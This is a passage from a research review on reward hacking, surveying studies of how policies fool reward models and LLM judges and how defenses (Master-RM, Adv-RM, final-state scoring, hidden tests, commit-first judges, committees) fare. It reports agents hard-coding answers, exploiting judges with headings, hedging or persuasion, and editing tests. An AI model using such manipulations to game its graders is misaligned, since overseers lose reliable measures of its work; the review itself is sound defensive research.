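If developers repair a grader only after discovering each manipulation, it remains vulnerable to the ones they haven't found. Some researchers think training on varied attacks can avoid this, because many manipulations exploit the same underlying error. For example, a reward model may favour bullet points because the better answers in its training data often had them. A policy can exploit that error in many ways. If training removes the error, every manipulation that relies on it should fail, including those nobody has found.

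*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) describes a training method based on this idea. It distinguishes causal attributes, which make an answer better, from spurious ones, which often accompany good answers but don't improve them. A language model rewrites answers so that each pair differs mainly in one causal attribute, and the reward model trains on these pairs. The method also places two answers under an unrelated question, which neither helps answer, and labels them a tie. If only one has bullet points, the tie label trains the reward model to give bullet points no credit when the content is irrelevant.

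In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) tested whether training a reward model to withstand one kind of change also helps it withstand others. They trained a model to give similar scores to an answer and its paraphrase. They then applied 28 transformations, such as typos and added quotation marks, that should not affect which of two answers is better. On ordinary chat prompts, the transformations other than paraphrasing lowered a standard reward model's accuracy by 15.9 percentage points and the paraphrase-trained model's by 8.3. On harder chat prompts, the drops were 17.1 and 8.9 points.

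These results are good evidence that protection can carry over, since the hardened model had trained only on paraphrases. On the harder prompts it was barely better even on paraphrases (a drop of 6.4 points instead of 6.6), so the training may have made its scores more stable in general. However, the hardened model was less accurate to begin with, which makes its drops look better than they are. On safety prompts, the drop across all transformations shrank from 9.2 to 5.8 points, but accuracy on the transformed prompts fell from 75.3% to 73.1%. Accuracy on transformed prompts rose by 3 to 4 points in the other three categories. The transformations were also fixed in advance, and Wu and colleagues expect attacks tuned to a particular reward model to do more damage.

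### Master-RM

Zhao and colleagues had found that judges accept responses consisting only of a heading or an opening phrase, so they built a judge called Master-RM to resist such responses. They started with 160,000 examples, each with a question, a reference answer, a response and a yes-or-no label from a larger model. They sampled 20,000 of the questions, had a small OpenAI model write step-by-step solutions, and kept only the first sentence of each solution. They labelled all 20,000 sentences as wrong because a first sentence usually restates the task without solving anything. They then fine-tuned two open-weight Qwen models, with 7 and 32 billion parameters, on the combined 180,000 examples.

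Zhao and colleagues used ten manipulations for the test, after checking that none appeared in the training data. Four were blank or a single punctuation mark, and six were opening phrases or headings, some of them not in English. They submitted each one as the entire response to every question in five test sets: three of maths problems, one covering many subjects, and NaturalReasoning, which has open-ended questions.

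| Judge | Average false-acceptance rate (%) | Average on NaturalReasoning (%) | Worst single case (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B, not fine-tuned | 12.6 | 15.2 | 31.0 |
| Qwen 7B, trained on the 160,000 examples only | 1.1 | 5.2 | 11.5 |
| Master-RM 7B | 0.1 | 0.7 | 2.9 |
| Master-RM 32B | 0.8 | 3.6 | 5.4 |

The 7B Master-RM accepted none of the ten manipulations on four of the five test sets. On the fifth, NaturalReasoning, seven occasionally passed. The larger model did worse, accepting nine of the ten on NaturalReasoning at rates between 1.3% and 5.4%. It also accepted manipulations on the many-subject set at rates of up to 0.2%.

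Most of the improvement over the original Qwen model came without the truncated solutions. Training on the 160,000 ordinary examples coincided with a drop in the rate from 12.6% to 1.1%, and adding the 20,000 truncated solutions reduced it to 0.1%. The original model also had different grading instructions, so training may not explain all of the first drop. The truncated solutions did little harm to normal grading. Cohen's kappa between the 7B Master-RM and human graders was 0.90 with them and 0.91 without them. Kappa measures agreement, corrected for chance, and equals 1 when agreement is perfect.

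Zhao and colleagues conclude that the defense generalizes to "unseen datasets and hacking attacks". It does generalize to new wording, but the test gives little evidence about new families of attack. The 20,000 training sentences and the ten test responses all lack a solution, so the judge only had to notice that. The punctuation marks were probably the least like the training sentences, and one of them produced the 7B model's worst result. A wrong answer with a full and plausible derivation would be a much harder test. Zhao and colleagues note that they did not study cues that come late in the reasoning, such as apparent self-checking.

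### Adv-RM

Whoever writes a list of attacks can include only what they think of. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, instead trained a policy to find manipulations, retrained the reward model on what it found, and repeated the process. Their method, Adv-RM, uses two reward models: the target, with score $R_1$, and a second one, with score $R_2$. The attacking policy looks for a response $y$ to a prompt $x$ that solves

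$$\max_y \; R_1(x,y) - \lambda R_2(x,y) \quad \text{subject to} \quad R_1(x,y) > T(x)$$

Here $T(x)$ is the target's average score for ordinary responses to the same prompt. The weight $\lambda$ is usually above 1, so that a low score from the second model counts for more than a high score from the target. With $\lambda = 2$, a response that scores 1.5 from the target and $-2$ from the second model is worth 5.5 to the attacker. A good response that scores 1.5 from both is worth $-1.5$.

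Bukharin and colleagues assume that a response is probably bad if two reward models disagree strongly about it. They checked this against a larger reward model, which they treated as the true measure of quality. The correlation between disagreement and quality was only $-0.05$ for ordinary responses, but $-0.70$ for responses from the attacking policy. Disagreement is therefore informative about quality mainly when it is large.

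The attack worked on three leading reward models. An attempt counted as a success if the target rated the attacking policy's response above the other response in the pair and the evaluator rated it below.

| Target | Success according to human evaluators (%) | According to DeepSeek-R1 (%) | According to Llama 405B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork 27B | 100 | 99 | 99 |
| Llama-Nemotron 70B | 83 | 71 | 24 |
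| Nemotron 340B | 79 | 76 | 82 |

Replacing words with synonyms, an older method, succeeded only 13% to 20% of the time according to the human evaluators.

The weaknesses differed between reward models. The Skywork model rewarded responses that repeated the prompt, Llama-Nemotron 70B rewarded nonsense in the middle of a long text, and Nemotron 340B rewarded text without punctuation. Attacks found on one model transferred weakly to the Skywork model, and not at all between the two Nemotron models. This is some evidence against the claim that manipulations have common causes, if that means causes shared by all graders. Errors within a single grader could still be related, and hardening one grader requires only that.

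To defend the reward model, Bukharin and colleagues paired each successful attack with an ordinary response that scored above average, and labelled the attack as rejected. They added about 1,000 of these pairs to the preference data, retrained the reward model from scratch, and attacked it again. After two rounds, the search no longer found successful attacks. They tested this defense on reward models with 8 billion parameters, not on the three larger models in the table.

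More importantly, in ordinary training, where the policy is trained only to earn reward, a hardened reward model let the policy keep improving for two to three times as many steps before reward hacking set in. Its best performance was only slightly higher than with a standard reward model, so hardening mainly delayed the decline. Tamber and colleagues report a similar benefit from combining several kinds of adversarial training. Policies trained with the hardened reward models drifted less from the starting model, and a language-model judge preferred their responses. Stronger adversarial training did not significantly increase that preference further.

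A delay in reward hacking is better evidence than a failed attack, because the policy may find manipulations that the attacker did not. But the attacker and the later policy both started from the same Llama model, and in at least part of the experiments they learned with the same training algorithm. Hardening against the manipulations this attacker finds may therefore protect less well when the policy is a different or more capable model.

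The protection also took three times as much compute as standard training. A standard run used 224 GPU-hours, 32 for the reward model and 192 for the policy. Two rounds of Adv-RM brought the total to 672, because each round required training another attacking policy and another reward model. A much simpler method, which compares responses to a prompt with random responses to other prompts, was a strong competitor, although training with Adv-RM was more stable.

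### What Adv-RM cannot find

Adv-RM searches for responses on which the two reward models disagree, so it misses errors that they share. If both give a bad response a score of 2, the attacker receives $2 - 2\lambda$, which is negative for any $\lambda$ above 1, so the objective discourages the attacker from exploiting shared errors. Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge this limitation.

It could be a large one. In their experiments with a simulated measure of quality, the two reward models were trained from the same base model on the same preference data, and only the order of the data differed. If longer responses had won too often in that data, both would probably have learned to favour length. Still, policies trained with the hardened reward model showed little of this particular problem.

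Evaluations of attacks on Llama-Nemotron 70B suggest that models may share errors in practice. Humans judged 83% of the attacks successful, but Llama 405B, a judge from the same family as the target, rated the response worse in only 24% of cases. Bukharin and colleagues warn that attacks may fool language-model judges too. A second reward model with the same weakness would help Adv-RM just as little.

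Policies performed best when the reward model had trained on about 1,000 attacks, and training it on more made them worse. Bukharin and colleagues suspect that the attacks were too similar to each other and that the reward model overfitted to them. If so, the method automates the search for attacks but doesn't provide the variety this view depends on.

Beigi and colleagues also set an attacker against a defender, but their defender is a detector that uses the reward model's internal state, so it doesn't depend on a second reward model giving a different score.

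### Theories of robustness to unseen attacks

Research on image classifiers offers two more precise accounts of when training on some attacks should protect against others. The simpler approach is to train against a set of changes so broad that it already contains the attacks nobody has thought of. *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, by Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi, aims for the set of all changes that a person would not notice. Since a computer cannot measure this directly, they use a neural network to estimate how different two pictures look:

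$$d(x_1,x_2) = \|\phi(x_1)-\phi(x_2)\|_2$$

The function $\phi$ gives the network's scaled internal responses to a picture, and $d$ is the straight-line distance between the responses to two pictures. Training works like Madry and colleagues' adversarial training, except that the search covers every altered picture whose distance $d$ from the original is within a fixed limit.

On pictures from 100 ImageNet categories, this classifier kept 32.5% accuracy when an attacker could choose, for each picture, the most damaging of five attacks the classifier had not trained on. The best alternative, trained on $L_2$ changes, kept 12.3%. On CIFAR-10, one version kept 27.8% against four attacks, while a classifier trained on all four kept 21.4%. So training on a well-chosen broad set can work better than training on the attacks used in the test. However, that version's accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10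 pictures was lower, at 71.6% compared with 84.0% for the classifier trained on all four attacks.

The method assumes that the neural distance matches human perception and that future attacks will stay within the chosen limit. In a study with about 14,000 judgements, the distance correlated well with how often people noticed a change. Nearly all the pictures vulnerable to $L_2$ changes or to warping were also vulnerable to the perceptual attack, so the five attacks, though nominally new to the classifier, lay largely inside the set it had trained on, while a conspicuous sticker on the picture would lie outside it.

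Even against attacks inside the set, protection depended on how thoroughly training searched for them. Training used a fast approximate attack, and a more thorough attack under the same kind of distance limit reduced the most robust classifiers to 2.4% accuracy on the ImageNet pictures and 9.8% on CIFAR-10.

A grader would need a similar measure for answers, one that treats two answers as close if they are equally good. But judging whether two answers are equally good is the grader's task. A general measure of similarity in meaning might work for paraphrases, but not for answers written from scratch.

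Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2022), in *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks*, take another approach and ask how much worse a classifier can do when the attacker has more options than it trained against. They call the training set of changes $S$ and the attacker's larger set $T$. They split the classifier into a feature extractor $h$, which turns a picture into a list of numbers, and a final layer that chooses the label. The variation of $h$ over a set of changes $N$ is

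$$V(h,N) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\max_{a,\,b\,\in\,N(x)} \big\lVert h(a)-h(b)\big\rVert\Big]$$

For each picture $x$, this takes the two altered versions, $a$ and $b$, whose features are furthest apart in a straight line, and then averages that distance over all pictures. If the variation is small, an attacker can't move the features far. Dai and colleagues prove that

$$L_T \le L_S + \rho\,\sigma\, s\big(V(h,S)\big)$$

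where $L_S$ and $L_T$ are the classifier's average losses under the worst changes in $S$ and $T$. The constants $\rho$ and $\sigma$ limit how quickly the loss and the final layer's output can change. The function $s$, called an expansion function, gives an upper limit on the variation over $T$ from the variation over $S$, and it must shrink to zero as the variation over $S$ does. Suppose that $\rho\sigma = 1$, that the variation over the training changes is 0.1, and that the variation over the larger set is never more than three times as large. Then the unforeseen attacks can add at most 0.3 to the loss.

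The argument depends on whether such a function exists. It must hold for every feature extractor the network could learn, and sometimes no function does. For example, if $S$ contains only unaltered pictures, the variation over $S$ is always zero, which gives no information about the variation over $T$.

The same thing can happen with a grader. Suppose developers train a reward model to ignore paraphrasing, but one of its internal features responds only to strings of random characters. No paraphrase contains such strings, so the feature never activates in training, and the training provides no signal to remove it. An attacker can still exploit it. The idea of a common cause therefore also depends on the assumption that the training attacks activate the same features as future ones.

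Dai and colleagues prove that an expansion function exists for certain linear feature extractors and pixel changes of limited size. They don't know whether one exists for neural networks in general, and they warn that their bound can be loose. They also measured variation in hundreds of saved copies of image classifiers, and in every comparison a straight line of fairly modest slope could bound the larger set's variation. These measurements are encouraging, but they cover only related kinds of pixel noise.

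The theory also suggests adding a penalty on variation to adversarial training as a defense. For one CIFAR-10 classifier trained on $L_\infty$ changes, the penalty raised accuracy against a mixture of attacks from 2.5% to 12.6% but lowered accuracy on unaltered pictures from 82.8% to 72.9%. Combined with perceptual training, it raised accuracy against the thorough perceptual attack from 9.8% to 30.8% with no loss on unaltered pictures. Reducing variation helps against attacks outside the training set, but in both cases the attacker still succeeded on most pictures.

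### When a search stops succeeding

Adv-RM's second round ended with a search that found nothing. That result alone doesn't show whether the reward model had few weaknesses left or the search could not find those that remained. The randomized detector that Carlini and Wagner attacked had also looked fairly robust until they redesigned their attack.

In a more recent experiment, reported in *AdvJudge-Zero*, Li, Wu and Liu (2025) hardened a 30-billion-parameter judge and then searched it again for short strings that would make it accept a wrong answer. None of the 807 candidates worked. But when they tried, on the same judge, several thousand strings found by searching two other models, at least one worked on about 10% of the questions.

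Few defenses have faced this kind of second test. Gupta and Joshi (2026) surveyed 58 studies of errors in automatic graders in *Checking the Checkers* and report that researchers have tested most remedies against only one kind of error. They add that almost all published error rates come from fixed sets of outputs, so the rates may understate how often a policy in training finds an error it can exploit, although nobody has measured this directly.

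Li and colleagues ran such a test on Master-RM, using strings found by searching general-purpose judges, again with each string as the entire response. They also tested the judge trained on the same 160,000 examples without the truncated solutions, so the comparison shows what those solutions contributed. The table gives the share of questions on which at least one manipulation in the collection passed.

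| Test set | Original ten, without truncated solutions (%) | Original ten, Master-RM (%) | Later strings, without truncated solutions (%) | Later strings, Master-RM (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME (competition maths) | 0.00 | 0.00 | 2.25 | 2.25 |
| MATH (high-school maths) | 0.55 | 0.00 | 10.77 | 9.63 |
| GSM8K (grade-school maths) | 0.00 | 0.00 | 9.18 | 8.86 |
| MultiRLVR (many subjects) | 0.63 | 0.02 | 2.48 | 2.33 |

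Master-RM's false-acceptance rate thus rose from practically zero to between 2% and 10%. Part of the rise is because Li and colleagues had far more than ten strings to try on each question. The rates are still low compared with those of the general-purpose judges, most of which accepted a wrong answer on more than 90% of questions, though the strings used on them were found by searching those judges directly. When Li and colleagues appended the strings to a wrong solution instead of replacing the solution with them, Master-RM accepted none in 200 trials. The judge without the truncated solutions also accepted none.

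Comparing the two judges gives less support to the claim that the added attacks protected against new ones. The 20,000 truncated solutions almost eliminated the few remaining successes of the original ten manipulations, but they lowered the success rate of the later strings by about one percentage point on MATH and by less than half a point on the other three sets. Most of Master-RM's resistance to the later strings was present without the truncated solutions, and probably came from training on 160,000 ordinary answers, right and wrong. If variety in the training data protected this judge, the protection came mainly from varied ordinary mistakes rather than varied deliberate attacks.

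## The view that scoring rules should make manipulation unprofitable

People who hold the third view expect any defense that learns from examples to fall short against new attacks, as Master-RM's truncated solutions did, because no list of manipulations is ever complete. They prefer a scoring rule under which a whole class of manipulations earns nothing, including those nobody has invented yet.

For example, a grader that strips all formatting from an answer before scoring it cannot reward bullet points, however a policy arranges them, but it can still reward padding or false confidence. The rule protects completely against only one class of manipulation, so its usefulness depends largely on how broad that class is.

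### Credit for the final state only

Yang and colleagues give the clearest demonstration, for agents that use software tools. In their benchmark, PartHackBench, an agent creates, edits, deletes and restores records. Each task has three to five goals, which are conditions on the records that a program can check. An agent that meets only some of the goals earns partial credit.

Suppose a task has three goals. One agent meets two and stops. Another meets all three and then undoes the third. Both leave the records in the same state, but a historical rule, which scores the best state ever reached, gives the first agent 0.67 and the second 1. A rule that scores only the final state gives both 0.67.

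To establish that two runs made equal progress, a separate program, the certifier, makes two lists for each run. The first, $c_{\text{state}}$, has a 1 for every goal that holds at the end and a 0 for every other goal. The second, $c_{\text{agent}}$, has a 1 only if the goal holds and the agent made the latest change that affected it. An honest run $H$ and a manipulated run $A$ form a valid pair only if both lists match entry by entry. Now take any scoring rule $f$ that depends on a run only through these lists, so that $f = \varphi(c_{\text{state}}, c_{\text{agent}})$ for some fixed formula $\varphi$. Then

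$$f(A) - f(H) = \varphi\big(c_{\text{state}}(A), c_{\text{agent}}(A)\big) - \varphi\big(c_{\text{state}}(H), c_{\text{agent}}(H)\big) = 0$$

because the same inputs give the same output. This holds for every manipulated run in a valid pair, whoever designed it.

For the other rules, Yang and colleagues had a language model write manipulated runs aimed at each rule, with three attempts per task. They counted an attack as successful if it raised the score by more than 0.10. They also took 14 honest runs, undid one or more of the goals, and checked whether the score fell.

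| Scoring rule | Successful attacks (of 18 tasks) | Undone goals noticed (of 14) | Average error on honest runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best state ever reached | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Best state ever reached, agent's own work only | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Language-model judge that sees the list of goals | 4 | 10 | 0.036 |
| Language-model judge that writes its own checklist | 3 | 12 | 0.041 |
| Final state, with or without the agent's share | 0 (by proof) | 14 | 0 |

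The historical rules made no errors on honest runs, so a developer who tested only on honest work would have rated them above both judges. But the judges were much harder to exploit. The largest gains against them were 0.25 and 0.14, compared with 0.6 against the historical rule.

Removing partial credit also makes these manipulations worthless. But an all-or-nothing rule gave all the honest, partly finished runs a zero, an average error of 0.54. A policy that never finishes a task would learn nothing from such a rule.

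### What the zero rests on

Yang and colleagues ran no attacks on the final-state rules because the result follows from how they define a valid pair. Like the guarantees for certified image classifiers, their guarantee covers exactly what the definition covers. An agent that meets two goals but deletes an unrelated record scores the same as one that meets them without doing damage. The guarantee also doesn't cover cost, length or quality of language.

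The proof also assumes that the scoring rule is applied to the true final state. PartHackBench keeps a log that the agent cannot alter, whereas some coding agents can edit the tests that grade them. The goals must also be about the final state. If the task is to keep a service running throughout a repair, the final state won't show whether the agent succeeded.

The rule for assigning credit also has a loophole. An agent can delete a colleague's record, restore it, and get the credit for making the latest change. The certifier would count this as additional progress by the agent, so it could never appear in the table as a successful attack.

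The result is still not trivial, because a developer could easily overlook the historical rule's failure, and the replacement removes it permanently without reducing accuracy. But the benchmark has only 18 small test tasks, all in an environment designed to have checkable goals.

### Features that should not affect the score

For most graders nobody can write down the formula $\varphi$. It is often possible, though, to name features that should not affect the score, change them, and see whether it moves. Akter, Shihab and Sharma (2026), in *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests*, turn this into a detector. Their Evaluator Stress Test takes an answer and makes five versions with the same content in a different format, for instance with bullet points turned into paragraphs. It makes five more that keep the format but paraphrase the content or reduce it to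 the key information. The judge scores them all, and the test computes

$$G = \frac{\Delta_{\text{fmt}}}{\Delta_{\text{fmt}} + \Delta_{\text{cnt}} + \epsilon}$$

where $\Delta_{\text{fmt}}$ is the average drop in score when the format changes, $\Delta_{\text{cnt}}$ is the average drop when the content changes, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. If an answer scores 8, and the averages are 6.5 for the reformatted versions and 7.5 for those with altered content, $G$ is 0.75. The test flags answers above 0.6.

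Akter and colleagues combine this with two other detectors. One checks whether the judge's scores diverge from human ratings, and the other looks for correct answers with invalid reasoning. They report that 74.2% of flagged outputs were manipulated and that the combination caught 78.6% of manipulated outputs. These figures are the same as those they give for one favourable case, summaries graded by GPT-4. Elsewhere, the paper gives 71.7% and 75.2% for all 1,200 human-labelled outputs.

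Akter and colleagues also tested whether the detector works with other ways of rewriting answers. They replaced its reformatting with three methods they had not used before, such as reordering sentences. The F1 score, which combines the two percentages into one number between 0 and 1, fell only from 0.734 to 0.709. This shows that the detector doesn't depend on one way of rewriting answers. But only the detector's rewriting was new, so the test gives little evidence about new manipulations.

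In a different experiment, Akter and colleagues tested manipulations that don't depend on format, using 150 examples each of confident false statements, flattering agreement with the user, and invented citations. The stress test alone caught 14%, 12% and 18% of them, respectively, compared with 76% of the manipulations that do depend on format. The full combination still caught 71% to 75%, mostly because of the comparison with human ratings. So the part that generalized across these families relied on human judgement, which automatic graders are supposed to reduce the need for.

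They also fine-tuned models that knew how the stress test worked and tried to evade it. The share of manipulated outputs caught fell from 78.6% to 68.7%, and the false-alarm rate rose from 5.1% to 12.3%. Adding the other detectors and a hardened judge brought the false-alarm rate back to 6.8%.

Akter and colleagues also offer a theorem that a high $G$ guarantees a gap between the judge's score and the true quality. Their proof assumes, without stating it, that the judge does not underrate the reformatted answer. Suppose an answer deserves a 9, and the judge gives it 8 as written, 6 without its headings and 7 with weaker content. Then $G$ is 0.67 and the test flags the answer, even though its score is too low. A high $G$ is evidence that format affects the judge's score, but it doesn't prove that the answer is overrated.

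When the combination flagged manipulation during training, Akter and colleagues cut the output's score by 20%, switched judges at random or filtered the data. People then preferred the trained model's outputs 60.4% of the time, up from 52.1%. Reducing the reward for manipulation can evidently help even when the detector misses a quarter of cases.

### Answers the policy cannot see

Another way to remove a class of manipulations is to compare the output with something outside the policy's control. In coding, this can be a set of hidden tests, since the policy cannot hard-code the answers to tests it has never seen.

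Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025), in *EvilGenie*, tried this on 154 hard programming problems. They gave three commercial coding agents visible tests that the agents could read and edit, and held back 30% of the tests, up to ten per problem. On the 145 problems with clear specifications, nine submissions passed the visible tests but failed a hidden one. Four of the nine were honest attempts that missed an unusual case or ran too slowly, two were outright manipulations, and three used shortcuts that work on many inputs without solving the problem. Three other shortcut solutions passed the hidden tests.

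As expected under this view, no incorrect hard-coded solution to a clear problem passed the hidden tests. The hidden tests were less effective against shortcuts because they came from the same pool as the visible tests and had the same gaps. Language-model judges that read the code did better. GPT-5 caught every known case on clear problems and wrongly flagged one honest solution. But the data contained only 12 true cases, and nobody had trained the agents to get past these judges.

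When a question has a known answer, the grader can check whether the response matches it. In *Gaming the Answer Matcher*, Khatore, Sridharan and colleagues (2026) used four language models as matchers and tried three manipulations: padding the response, hedging between several answers, and giving the right answer first and a contradictory one later. All three mostly lowered scores. When the matcher had to reply "correct" or "incorrect", hedging turned a failure into a pass on at most 9% of questions in a set of graduate-level science problems. When it could give partial credit, hedging raised the score on 13% to 49% of them, though this counts even tiny rises. The smallest matcher, Gemma-2-2B, was an exception. It gave inflated scores and in some cases marked every response correct.

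These manipulations were fixed instructions, and Khatore and colleagues say that stronger, adaptive ones should be tested next. There is already reason for caution, because the judges that accepted bare headings as maths solutions in the experiments that led to Master-RM also had a reference answer. A reference answer makes manipulation unprofitable only if the grader actually compares the response with it.

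References are also poorly suited to some tasks. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) reports that a reference answer raised a judge's balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on right and on wrong answers, from 0.645 to 0.919. But when the judge checked summaries, which can be written well in many ways, a reference led it to flag more correct sentences as wrong. The increase was small and depended on the scoring method.

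### Judges that commit to an answer first

If there is no reference answer, the judge can produce one. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) trained models on grade-school maths against a judge that had no reference answer. The judge's pass rate rose from 72% to 94%, but only 20% of the answers were correct. Zhou's explanation is that a judge that reads a proposed answer assesses how plausible it is. The remedy is for the judge to solve the problem and commit to an answer before it sees the model's, then accept the model's answer only if the two match. When this procedure supplied the reward, the false-acceptance rate stayed at zero throughout training.

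The order of the steps seems to matter most. *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors* (Gozel, 2026) reports that Zhou measured a false-acceptance rate of 71.9% when the judge worked through the problem with the proposed answer in view, and 1.2% when it committed to its own answer first. Gozel then examined 24 default judge configurations from eight popular evaluation frameworks. Nine had the judge work through the problem with the proposed answer in view, and none had it commit first.

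Gozel also tested the method on four small programming tasks. In each of twelve rounds, a model wrote eight programs, and the two best-scoring programs seeded the next round. Half the score came from visible tests and half from a judge. The table counts programs in two runs of each task that scored at least 0.8 but failed hidden tests.

| Task | Ordinary judge (of 96) | Judge that commits first (of 96) |
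|---|---|---|
| Merge overlapping intervals | 90 and 93 | 0 and 0 |
| Read durations written as text | 37 and 41 | 50 and 75 |

On the first task, the winning programs merged intervals that do not touch. The ordinary judge found the faulty line, described what it did, and cited it as a reason for full marks. On the second task, the judge's own solution was wrong because it accepted badly formed input. In one run, the programs ended up passing 66.7% of the hidden checks, the same as that solution, while their average score was 0.99. The other two tasks were too easy to produce a gap between score and correctness.

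Committing first therefore removes persuasion as a way to earn reward, but a policy can still earn reward by reproducing the judge's mistakes. Gozel proposes a check that takes little work, in which the judge solves some tasks and hidden tests grade its solutions. The check gave the right warning on durations, which the judge failed to solve in three tries. It was less convincing on intervals, because the judge solved that task only once in three tries, yet both runs with that judge were clean. The judge may have been lucky with the solutions it committed to. The study is small and Gozel is founding a company that assesses automatic graders, but the run records are public.

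### Committees and stacked filters

Developers who cannot make any single grader safe often combine several. In the doctoral thesis *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*, Maloyan (2026) measured how well this works against an evolutionary search for text that changes a judge's verdict. An attack succeeded if it reversed a comparison or moved a score by at least two points.

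| Defense | Attack success rate (%) |
|---|---|
| None (the most vulnerable judge) | 73.8 |
| Best single filter | 58.4 |
| Three filters together | 42.1 |
| Committee of three models | 39.4 |
| Committee of five models | 26.8 |
| Committee of seven models | 19.3 |

The margins of error are 5 to 7 percentage points, so three filters and a committee of three did about equally well. The 10% to 19% that Al Masoud and colleagues cite for committees of seven is almost certainly not independent support. It comes from an earlier study by Maloyan and a co-author, which used the same attack and models and reported the same maximum success rate.

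The usual argument for committees is Condorcet's jury theorem. If the members err independently and each is right more than half the time, a majority vote is right more often than any one member, and its accuracy approaches 100% as the committee grows. Seven members who are each right 60% of the time give a correct majority 71% of the time. If each member is right less than half the time, a majority vote is right less often than any one member. Under attack, Maloyan's most vulnerable judge was right about 26% of the time, and a committee of seven independent judges like that would be right only 8% of the time.

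The theorem therefore cannot explain the results, as Maloyan acknowledges. Maloyan suggests instead that an attack tailored to one model transfers only partly to models with other architectures, which would protect a committee from attacks aimed at a single member. There is much less reason to expect this protection if a policy trains on the committee's vote, because training would then favour whatever fools most members.

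Zhou's results fit this concern. A strict committee of judges from three model families still accepted 55% of the wrong answers that the policy had learned to write for a single judge, and training against a committee did not solve the problem. Judges also share errors when they are not under attack. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examined 92 errors that one automatic judge made on health questions. Three other judges gave the same wrong verdict 55.8% of the time, about twice the 27.5% expected if their errors were independent. The three judges' median verdict never beat the best single judge. Shared errors therefore limit committees much as they limit Adv-RM.

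Maloyan also studied a competition in which language models had to keep a secret behind three layers of defense. The layers cut the attack success rate from about 90% to between 15% and 25%, but no combination of filters stopped all four families of attack. Three families disguised the text, and converting every input to a standard form before filtering dealt with them. A scoring rule that ignores formatting uses the same idea. The fourth misled the model about the purpose of the request, which could not be converted to a standard form.

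### What nobody can specify

The main objection to this view is that a guarantee covers only what someone can specify, and much of what makes an answer good is hard to specify. Legal essays are a typical example. *GPBam* (2026), a benchmark of German public-law exams, has a model solution for every case, but a good essay can make equivalent arguments in very different words, so similarity to the solution can't determine the grade. The benchmark takes the median score of three language-model judges from different developers, which has the weaknesses of grading by committee.

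Specifying goals is hard even for simple tasks. One of the judges in PartHackBench wrote its own checklists from the task instructions, and only 49 of the 79 conditions it listed corresponded one-to-one to the benchmark's goals. A different breakdown isn't necessarily wrong, but a guarantee based on the checklists would have covered something other than what the benchmark's designers intended.

A bad specification can also make honest work score poorly. Nine of the *EvilGenie* problems had faulty tests, for instance ones that accepted only one of several valid answers. Gabor and colleagues found that the three agents hard-coded answers to four, three and two of these nine problems, respectively, compared with one, three and none of the 145 clear problems.

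Yang and colleagues use a program to check every condition that can be checked against the final state, a log to determine who gets credit, and a language-model judge only for the ambiguous remainder. If checkable conditions carry 70% of the weight in a rubric and the judge decides the other 30%, fooling the judge can add at most 0.3 to the score. *GPBam* takes a more modest step in this direction. For each case, it also submits the model solution, the solution to a different case, and an answer that merely repeats the facts. Even though nobody can define a good legal essay, everyone can agree that the last two should score badly.

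Narrowing the judge's role limits how much a manipulation can inflate the score, but it may not reduce the training incentive by as much. Group relative policy optimization computes each response's advantage by subtracting the group's average score and dividing by the standard deviation. Suppose all eight responses to a prompt earn the checkable 0.7, and one also gets 0.3 by fooling the judge. Its advantage is 2.47, the same as if the judge had decided the whole score. If only four of the eight earn the 0.7, and one of those four fools the judge, its advantage falls to 1.44, while the other three get 0.73 each. The checkable part of the score therefore protects best while the policy still has something to learn from it. Once the policy reliably meets every checkable condition, differences in reward come entirely from the part the judge decides.

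## Does protection carry from one kind of manipulation to another?

Developers who can't write a scoring rule that excludes a manipulation have to train the grader on the manipulations they have collected. This training protects against other kinds of manipulation only if it removes a weakness in the grader that those kinds also exploit. Tamber et al. and Li et al. tested whether protection carries over by varying which manipulations a grader was trained on and then attacking it with others.

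### One family in training, four in the test

Tamber and colleagues hardened reward models built on a Llama model with 3 billion parameters. Three of their methods use edited text: small random edits to characters and words, token swaps guided by the grader's gradients, or insertions of unrelated sentences. Each training response gets one such edit, and the loss becomes

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{pref}} + w \cdot \max\big(0,\; r(x,\tilde y) - r(x,y)\big)^2$$

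where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{pref}}$ is the usual loss on preference pairs, $r$ is the score, $y$ is the original response to prompt $x$ and $\tilde y$ is the edited version. The weight $w$ sets the strength of the training. For gradient-guided swaps it is 0.5 at the medium setting and 16 at the strongest. If an edit raises a response's score from 1.0 to 1.5, the penalty is 0.125 at the medium setting and 4 at the strongest. An edit that lowers the score adds no penalty.

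One further method shifts the model's embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens inside it, by a small amount in the direction that increases the loss. Another is the kind of paraphrase training that Wu and colleagues used. A combined version uses all the methods except paraphrasing.

Tamber and colleagues tested the models on 100 prompts, each with one chosen and three rejected responses that every model had ranked correctly. Three of the four attacks edited each rejected response for up to 512 search steps to try to make it outscore the chosen one. One of these used swaps proposed by a second language model, and none of the training methods included it. The fourth attack inserted new sentences into the chosen responses. The table gives attack success rates at medium training strength, with the average number of edits in brackets.

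| Reward model trained against | Small edits (%) | Gradient-guided swaps (%) | Model-proposed swaps (%) | Inserted sentences (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 93.3 (98) | 95.3 (94) | 99.3 (49) | 2.33 |
| Small edits | 67.0 (256) | 88.0 (176) | 96.0 (71) | 1.79 |
| Gradient-guided swaps | 73.7 (226) | 68.3 (258) | 97.0 (76) | 2.04 |
| Shifted embeddings | 89.0 (148) | 92.7 (123) | 98.0 (66) | 1.99 |
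| Inserted sentences | 85.0 (163) | 92.0 (142) | 97.7 (74) | 0.03 |
| Paraphrases | 92.7 (128) | 94.0 (118) | 98.7 (61) | 2.23 |
| All except paraphrases | 62.7 (276) | 64.7 (272) | 97.0 (83) | 0.03 |

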